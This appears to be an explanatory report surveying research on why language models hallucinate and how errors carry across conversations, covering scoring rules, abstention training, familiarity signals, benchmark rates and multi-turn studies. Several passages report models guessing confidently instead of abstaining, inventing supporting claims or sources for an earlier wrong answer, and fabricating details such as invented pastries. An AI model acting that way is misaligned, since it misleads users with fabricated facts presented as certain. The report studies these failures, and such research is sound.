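Here *r* is the key to the right answer and *w* is the key to the wrong one. The first ratio compares how common the two associations are in the training data, and the second compares how well the question fits them. If the Clapton association is four times as common and the question fits the Stewart association only three times as well, the Clapton association is stronger by four to three. The formula assumes that the model has both facts, that no other association matters, and that a question's fit reflects how often its words occurred with each association in training.

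*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested how often models go wrong when they have the facts, using 2,925 questions that each describe one of two similar scientists. The researchers also asked the models, separately for each scientist, about the fact that distinguishes the two. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, between 36 and 80 percent of the wrong choices were on questions where the model had answered both of these simpler questions correctly. The 80 percent figure is less striking because it comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered both correctly for about 97 percent of the questions, so most of its few errors had to be among them.

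With little reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 7.9 percent of the cases where it had answered both simpler questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in its context, so that it no longer had to recall the facts, it compared them correctly on all 2,925 questions.

The errors seem to come from particular associations, such as the link between a person and an award. Fame doesn't explain them, because every model made fewer errors on the 61 percent of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two than on the rest. Associations can also mislead models when there is no fact to recall. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which would leave the car behind, presumably because people usually walk such short distances.

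If a particular phrase pulls the model towards the wrong answer, removing it should help. *When the Wrong Key Wins* tested this on 91 questions about scientists that a small Llama model had got wrong, asking each one ten more times. The model gave the right name in 37.9 percent of tries with nothing neutralised, 52.4 percent with the phrase favouring the wrong scientist neutralised, and 15.4 percent with the phrase favouring the right scientist neutralised. Neutralising a random phrase as long as the misleading one made almost no difference. The model had got all 91 questions wrong at first, yet more than a third of its later answers were right even with nothing neutralised, so competition between associations can make a model contradict itself from one try to the next.

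### Changing how often a model sees an association

These results show that certain phrases make a model more likely to give a particular answer, but they don't show that the training data caused this. To test that, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and trained three existing models, each with about 3 billion weights, on 40 sentences per person. In one condition, two invented institutions each appeared in two of the sentences about each person. In the most unequal condition, the first institution appeared in 28 of the sentences about one person in the pair and the second in two. For the other person, the first appeared in two and the second in 28.

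The models then read short biographies of both people and had to choose between them. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the answer depended on other details. Even so, the institution shifted the models' preference towards the person they had seen with it more often. After equal exposure, swapping one institution for the other changed the relative probability of the two names by 3 percent or less per token. After the most unequal exposure, the change was about 7 percent in Llama 3.2, 26 percent in Qwen2.5 and 76 percent in Ministral 3. The effect grew with exposure in all three repetitions with each model.

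This is good evidence that unequal exposure can cause such a bias. But the experiment further trained existing models, adjusting only their last few layers (the successive stages in which a model processes text). It didn't alter the original pretraining data, so it can't show that unequal exposure there led the models to favor Clapton over Stewart. It also measured a shift in preference between two names, which may often be too small to change the answer.

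### Traces of the right answer inside a model

Researchers can also search a model's internal calculations for an answer it doesn't give. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they tried to read the right one from its middle layers. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher there than up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

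A decoder trained to find the right answer recovered it in 27 to 31 percent of failures. A similar decoder trained on random labels found it in 10 to 15 percent, so some of these hits are due to chance. Three different decoders agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures. Most failures therefore showed no clear trace of the right answer, though a better decoder might find it in more of them.

These results are less hopeful than those from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the two sets don't conflict. The models here are far smaller, and the Gemma results show that small models fail to encode many facts. Whether a first token is readable is also a different measure from whether a model can complete a Wikipedia sentence. Both sets of results show that a model can hold information about the right answer and still give a wrong one.

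Ruscio and Thompson also raised the internal support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The right answer's first token then ranked highest in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but only 31 to 38 percent of the full answers were correct. The edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact, because the researchers had to supply the answer, and answers that were readable before the edit were no easier to recover. An earlier version of the paper divided models into two groups with different causes of failure, but Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that conclusion after finding a processing error that had distorted their measurements.

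Their most useful result for consistency comes from asking the same question in different formats, such as "Q:" instead of "Question:". In each model they found between 18 and 45 cases where one format produced the right answer and another a wrong one. They then copied the internal state from the successful attempt into the later layers of the failed one. This restored the correct first token as the top prediction in 56 to 89 percent of cases, while a state copied from a different question did so in at most 12 percent. In these cases the model could produce the fact, but a small change in the prompt's format stopped it.

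## When a model guesses, and why its guesses vary

At turn 3 of the concert session, the assistant could have written "I don't know" instead of a birth date. When a fact is missing from the weights, or is stored there but the model can't retrieve it, the model hallucinates only if it answers anyway. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but hallucinations persist. In a talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala blamed this on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

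### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away *L* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table also shows the expected score for an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right.

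| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing a random birthday is better than not answering, because the guess is right once in 365 tries on average. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average.

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a more helpful reply with factual errors.

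The scoring rule can change which model appears better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

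When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8 percent against 20.2. Its extra guesses added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Benchmarks affect a model indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training methods and decide which version to release. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, uses scores to change the model directly. The model generates several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, a correct guess scores higher than an abstention and a wrong guess scores no lower. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but entirely suppressed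 abstention, which led to many hallucinations.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can reverse this. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first, even on questions it got wrong. The researchers then gave full marks for either a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty. After training, the model abstained on 55.2 percent of one set of questions and 27.5 percent of another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms. The model could have earned full marks by abstaining on everything. The researchers think it didn't because continuing to give the answers it was confident about required a smaller change in its behaviour.

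Other models are less stable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and varied the reward for "I don't know". Granite, with 2 billion weights, never abstained when the reward was −0.5 points and always abstained when it was 0.3. At the same 0.3 reward, a Qwen model abstained on 41 percent of questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. The method didn't reduce hallucinations on open questions, because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

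A natural compromise is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so that answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. But *KARL* found that this scheme can teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a hard question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". The average score is −0.75, so the two abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. If this happens on enough hard questions early on, the model starts abstaining on easy ones too. Once all eight answers are "I don't know", they all score the same, so training has no better answer to reinforce.

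*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses such failures and presents them as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model gets the question right. The reward is 1 if all its attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer.

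### Signals of familiarity

A model can abstain on the right questions only if it has some internal signal of what it can answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features responded to the names of people, films, cities and songs that the model had facts about, and others responded to unfamiliar names.

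The researchers then altered these features. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal could make the assistant decline questions about names it knew, and strengthening the "familiar" signal could make it invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the features using the base model, yet the same features affected the finished assistant's refusals, which suggests that post-training builds on a signal already present after pretraining.

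*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active by default. A familiar name suppresses these features, which can allow the model to answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

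The suppression can also happen when the model has no answer to give. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues think his name was familiar enough to turn off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. This is one example, traced through an approximation of the model's calculations, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations begin this way. But the explanation fits the composer at turn 3, whose name may appear in dozens of concert reviews that never mention her birthday. Her name would then be familiar, but the model would have to guess the date.

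A later test by Kalai and colleagues suggests that models judge poorly how likely they are to be right. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were too confident even when the prompt specified how confident they needed to be. In ordinary use, people rarely give models this help by stating how serious an error would be.

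### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It calls the result a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate excludes right answers, so it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

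The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% | November |
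| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October |

The rate depends on the settings. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at only 4 percent with medium effort. Still, the gap between Google's models and the others is large, which shows that a strong model doesn't have to guess often. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8 percent.

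A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors either. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best accuracy on the test, 79 percent, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore get about 12 percent of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57 percent, because those errors are 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it doesn't answer correctly. If it learned the answers to five of the roughly nine in every hundred on which it now abstains, its rate would rise to 75 percent even though it made no more errors.

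In the main ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy counts for 10 percent of a model's total score and not guessing, measured by the hallucination rate, counts for 5 percent. Unlike most of the tests in Kalai and colleagues' survey, this ranking therefore gives developers some reason to train models to abstain.

### When guesses agree and when they don't

Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, so its hallucination rate can't show whether a model would make the same guess again. That depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that two independent attempts agree is

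*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

Suppose the composer's birthday is missing from the training data. The model might give all 365 dates the same probability, give a common date such as 1 January slightly more than the rest, or put 90 percent on the birthday of a famous composer with the same surname. The table shows how often two attempts would agree in each case, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other dates. For simplicity, it assumes the model picks a date in a single random draw, although a real model may need several tokens to write one.

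| Probability of the favourite date | Agreement at temperature 1 | Agreement at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (no favourite) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 90% | 81% | nearly 100% |

In the first case, the user will almost certainly get two different dates from two fresh attempts. In the last case, the two dates will usually match and both will be wrong. Although the gap in the training data is the same in both cases, only the first user has reason to suspect a wrong answer.

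The middle row shows how misleading agreement can be. At a temperature of 1, the model gives its most likely date only one time in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises that to about eight times in ten. The more consistent answers make the model seem more certain, but it has no more information about the composer.

These figures apply only to fresh attempts. At turn 40 of the concert session, the date from turn 3 is still in the conversation and can influence the new answer.

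Different wordings can also produce different guesses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that changing a prompt could change a model's individual answers while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. They concluded that many hallucinations are random guesses rather than persistent misconceptions. The overall results of Calderon and colleagues' tests with reworded questions could have hidden this kind of variation.

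### Detecting guesses by asking again

If guesses vary, repeating a question can expose them. The software has to compare what the answers mean, because "14 March" and "March 14th" are different strings but the same date. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a measure called semantic entropy for this. It sorts a model's answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread:

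entropy = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …)

Here *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. For ten answers, the entropy is 2.3 if every date is different, about 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and zero if all ten agree. A high value means the model may be guessing. But the calculation doesn't involve checking whether the answers are correct, so ten answers that all wrongly give the famous composer's birthday also score zero.

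Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler check on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers reported scores with and without a penalty of one point per error, and the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers. The results, as percentages of all questions, are:

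| Model | Wrong, before → after | Right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 → 9 | 71 → 61 |
| GPT-5 | 44 → 14 | 49 → 42 |
| Grok 4 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 → 20 | 37 → 34 |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors, which suggests that their wrong answers were often unstable. It also removed some right answers, because a model that gives the right date once may give another date the next time. The check made every model look worse on accuracy alone, so a developer who wants to do well on an ordinary leaderboard has a reason not to use it.

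The remaining errors were mostly wrong answers that the model had given twice, though some may have been differing answers that it misjudged as consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 kept two thirds of its errors. Before the check, it had abstained on about a third of the questions, while the other models had abstained on 7 percent or fewer. Perhaps it was already declining the questions on which its answers would have varied most, which would leave a larger share of stable errors. If so, repeated questioning will expose fewer of a model's errors as the model gets better at abstaining.

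### Memorising a false statement in post-training

Post-training can also make a guess more stable. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied what happens when a model invents something in its reasoning but still gets the final answer right. In their example, a model considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and correctly names Everest as the answer. The grader checks only the final answer, so training reinforces the whole attempt, including the sentence about Arizona.

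The researchers trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on 3,609 questions each from two collections. One collection covered general knowledge, and the other covered stories and articles that the researchers had taught the models beforehand. GPT-4.1-mini found false statements in successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options. The researchers then tested the models at eight points during training to see whether they chose the false statement more often after the training step that had rewarded it.

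They did, by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements that the models produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points, so training probably did not simply make the models more confident about everything. Rewarding a false statement also made the models less likely to abstain. When "None of the above" was an option and the right answer, they became 7.23 points less likely to choose it.

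The changes are modest, and choosing a false statement from a list isn't the same as producing it unprompted. But the models also assigned a higher probability to writing the rewarded statements themselves, which is closer to ordinary use. In this way, an invented date that was at first one of many random guesses could become a model's most likely answer. The model would then repeat that date more often, so asking again would be less likely to expose the error.

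On the general-knowledge questions, retracting a false statement in the reasoning made almost no difference to how strongly the models memorised it. The gap between retracted and unretracted statements was at most 0.18 points for any model. Training had rewarded the words of the false statement along with the words that retracted it.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because the training method, GRPO, measures each attempt's score against the average for the same question. If only one attempt in eight is right, its score is seven times as far above the average as each right attempt's score is when seven in eight are right. Training then reinforces any false statement in that attempt correspondingly more. A model is also most likely to guess on hard questions.

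After a second training pass through the questions, the models generally recalled the false statements about as well as they had soon after the original reward. A common safeguard, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point, reduced the memorisation by only about half a point.

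## How an early wrong answer affects the rest of a conversation

At turn 40 of the concert session, the user asks again for the composer's birth date. The assistant's answer from turn 3 is still in the conversation, so it influences the new answer.

### A guess that is in view, and one that isn't

Suppose the assistant wrote "14 March" at turn 3, when all 365 dates were equally likely. Nothing in the transcript marks the date as a guess. The model continues the transcript, and in most text, people who have given a date repeat it when asked again, so "14 March" is now a very likely answer. If the user asks where the date comes from, the model is likely to cite a source that supports it, and it may invent that source too. The user then has two matching answers and a reference, all of which come from one random draw.

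The first answer may later be missing from the context, because the software dropped the oldest messages or compaction left the date out of its summary. If the user asks again after turn 60, the model then has to guess again, and its answer may contradict the date on the printed leaflet. The contradiction appears at that point because the context was lost, but the model made the mistake at turn 3. Asking again is therefore a useful check only in a new conversation, where the first answer can't influence the second.

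### Snowballing hallucinations

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that ChatGPT and GPT-4 can follow a wrong answer with further false claims that support it. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and the product is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers call this a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier error but rejects when asked about it on its own.

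"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time, before working through the question. That word then stayed in the context, and the explanation had to fit it. GPT-4 answered only 16.6 percent of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9 percent. When asked about their false claims in a new session, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of its own as false and ChatGPT 67 percent. The correct answer to these follow-up questions was always "no", so any tendency to say "no" would have raised the scores.

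Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and most of the other errors. But in about 95 percent of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, a mistake in its reasoning led to further false claims. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so they are less likely to commit to an answer with their first word, but they can still build on an earlier mistake.

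Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested newer models on conversations that start from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding. Another model wrote the follow-up questions, and a judging system checked the answers, reading cited sources in full where it could. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 30 percent of the time with web search and about 60 percent without it. Hallucinations became more common in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to early errors carrying over. That is plausible, but later turns also have longer contexts and may concern more obscure details, which could also contribute to the increase.

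### Changing the errors without changing the length

To separate these causes, researchers need to vary the errors in a conversation while keeping its length the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a deliberately easy task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

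If a model had a constant 99 percent chance of getting each turn right, it would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this first test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

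Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, choosing what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start because of the conversation's length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with more than 200 billion weights remained almost perfect. But when the history contained more wrong answers, accuracy fell in these large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its context, with the wrong sums in the transcript serving as the examples.

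With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked through each new turn separately. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

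Prompting helped much less. Models without this training still repeated the pattern of errors when the researchers told them to think step by step. Instructions to check the previous total at each turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept repeating a search that had already failed. They acknowledge these judgements are subjective, so the running-total experiment is stronger evidence.

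### Instructions split across several turns

An early answer can also go wrong because the user hasn't yet given all the information needed. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested what happens when the user supplies the rest later. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One is a maths problem about Josh, who buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150 percent. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

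GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the full instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. After each reply, the software checked whether the model had attempted an answer and, if so, graded it. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left. Each conversation received the score of its best attempt. This favored the split version, because a model given the whole instruction at once had only one attempt.

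The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each format, at a temperature of 1, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. They calculated two measures from the ten scores for each instruction and averaged them over all instructions:

- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does in its best runs.
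- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between its best and worst runs.

On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in six, its average falls to 60 and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude remains 100. Its aptitude would still be 100 with only two successes. A model whose aptitude falls only slightly may therefore fail most of the time.

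Splitting the instructions reduced average performance by 39 percent. Aptitude fell by about 15 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. Strong and weak models lost similar proportions of their scores, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. GPT-4.1's average scores show the pattern:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
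|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Performance fell even when the instruction was split into only two parts. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 when it received each instruction whole and 49 when it received each in two parts. Dividing the instructions further made less difference.

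At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o's unreliability dropped to 2.8 on whole instructions but remained about 30 on split instructions, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Models' output can still vary slightly at that setting, and a one-token difference in an early reply can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

### What the one-message control shows

The middle column of the table is the control. When the 15 models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they averaged 95.1 percent of their score with the original instruction. Missing information or different wording in the pieces therefore didn't cause the fall. Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions whose one-message version scored below 80 percent of the original in early trials, so this control was likely to do fairly well. But even 80 percent is well above the 61 percent that remained when the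 pieces came in separate messages.

A full context window can't explain the fall either, since most of the conversations used fewer than 8,000 tokens. The two remaining differences from the control are that the pieces arrive in separate messages and that the model's own replies come between them.

Several findings suggest that a model's early replies can make its later answers worse. On the Python and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Problems that lead to early answers may be harder for other reasons, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Models also seemed to keep parts of their failed attempts. Their eventual correct Python functions were on average 27 percent longer than those they wrote from the whole instruction.

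In one conversation, a user asked a small Llama model for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what they were. The model invented four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille. When the user mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls, the model added them as a fifth kind and kept revising its invented figures. Its final answer, 45,000 calories, covered only some blueberry muffins and left out the 40,000 calories in the cinnamon rolls.

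Splitting did no harm in a translation task where each message added two more German sentences. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, so the model could simply add to its previous answer. In the other tasks, a new piece could make the whole previous answer wrong.

Later, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 107 database instructions, each split across separate messages. The model solved 56.1 percent with the full history and 69.2 percent with its earlier replies removed and the user's messages kept. Combining the user's messages into one gave 63.6 percent. Splitting the instructions therefore did no visible harm once the model's replies were gone.

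Most of what a model writes seems harmless, and a few passages seem to account for much of the effect on accuracy. The researchers tested the effect of removing each of 111 passages from the model's side of 30 conversations. The average effect was close to zero. But for 16 of the passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance.

Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from their wrong sums but didn't help o3 or DeepSeek-R1 with split instructions. In the running-total task, the model has everything it needs at every turn and can ignore the pattern of earlier mistakes. With a split instruction, though, the model at first lacks some details, and reasoning can lead it to assume them. The replies of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also 33 percent longer than those of the other models, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend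 to contain more assumptions.

### Newer models and real users

Researchers have found similar falls in answer quality with models newer than the 15 in the original experiment. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) turned 750 questions that require several facts into conversations in which the user adds one clue at a time. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. Answer quality fell by 17 percent when the models had no access to documents. When the system searched a document collection using all the user's messages so far, answer quality fell by 11.7 percent and unreliability rose by 47 percent. Part of the loss came from the search step, because clues in conversational wording sometimes retrieved worse documents than the original question did.

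These falls are smaller than 39 percent, but that doesn't show that newer models are less affected, because the tasks required short factual answers rather than programs or summaries. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the simulated user also changed earlier requests, and the performance of models such as GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 fell by up to about 30 percent.

All these experiments use simulated users, which may not behave like real ones. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that when GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, only 10.2 percent of the conversations passed their test of naturalness. They also warn that an assistant can appear to fail when the simulated user has left out a requirement. In the split-instruction study, Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and found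 that such errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2 percent of them.

It is unclear whether simulated users make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Laban and colleagues think their results probably underestimate it, because real users also misunderstand terms, get frustrated and give up. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supports this view. It compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found that the simulated ones were too cooperative, which made agents look more successful. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Neither 2026 study used split instructions.

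Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, object that real conversations rarely consist of one instruction in pieces. In the real chats they analysed, 36.4 percent of the user's later messages made sense without the earlier conversation. An early mistake should matter less in such chats, but they also found mistakes that carried over. One user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code that caused a bug, but wrote correct code when it could not see that earlier reply. The size of the fall in simulations may therefore not apply to ordinary use, but earlier replies do affect later ones there too.

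### Restarting, restating and condensing

A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong can repeat the requirements or start again. Laban and colleagues compared versions of both on four of their tasks:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at the start | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| New conversation with all pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
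| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating all the requirements at the end helped, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it got them all at once in a new conversation. The only difference was the earlier conversation, and the final message even stated that the model's previous answers were wrong. A standing instruction that the user might not give all the details at once, and that the model could ask for them, raised GPT-4o's score by only about one point.

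Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again with all their requirements in one message. They suggest having the model write this message, using the prompt "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far." Results in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* suggest a risk in this. In that study, a second model listed the user's requirements and then compared the assistant's work with the list. Without this help, the assistant scored 60 percent on a set of hard maths problems. With it, the assistant scored 80 percent when the second model saw only the user's messages while writing the list, but 40 percent when it also saw the assistant's replies. These were single trials, but they suggest that users should check the model's list against what they said.

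The same problem can affect summaries. On the database task, GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1 percent with the full history and between 47.7 and 53.3 percent when a model condensed the history faithfully. The differences are small enough to be chance, but condensing clearly didn't help. When it wasn't told to look for errors, the summarising model didn't point out any mistakes by the assistant in 340 summaries, so the summaries carried the assistant's wrong assumptions forward. GPT-5.4-mini solved 75.7 percent when the software rebuilt the conversation from the user's requirements and the work that the second model had judged correct.

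*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from condensing. Its method condenses the history in the background, and it narrowed the gap between single-message and multi-turn performance across 13 models. A version rebuilt for the database experiment scored 60.7 percent, but it had changed only 6 of the 107 conversations, so chance probably explains most of the gain. Making it condense sooner lowered the score to 47.7 percent. These conversations were short, and the method may be more useful in long ones.

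Huang and colleagues replaced each of the model's replies in real chats with a one-sentence summary. A judging model often rated the resulting answers as highly as those written with the full history, and sometimes higher. A one-sentence summary may leave out most of the faulty detail that a longer one would keep. The judging model also compared the general quality of answers, whereas the database test checked whether each query returned the right result.

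Removing the model's replies works only if the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In a simulated telephone-support task, an agent ran tests on a customer's connection, and the results appeared only on its side of the conversation. Three models solved between 68 and 79 percent of the cases with the full history. Without their own earlier turns, they solved none, because they repeated the same tests until they ran out of steps. Rebuilding the conversation avoided this failure but didn't improve on the full history. In the concert session, the assistant's own turns may likewise contain the only record of which performers it has already emailed. Restarting from the user's messages would remove the invented birth date, but the assistant might then email the same performers twice.

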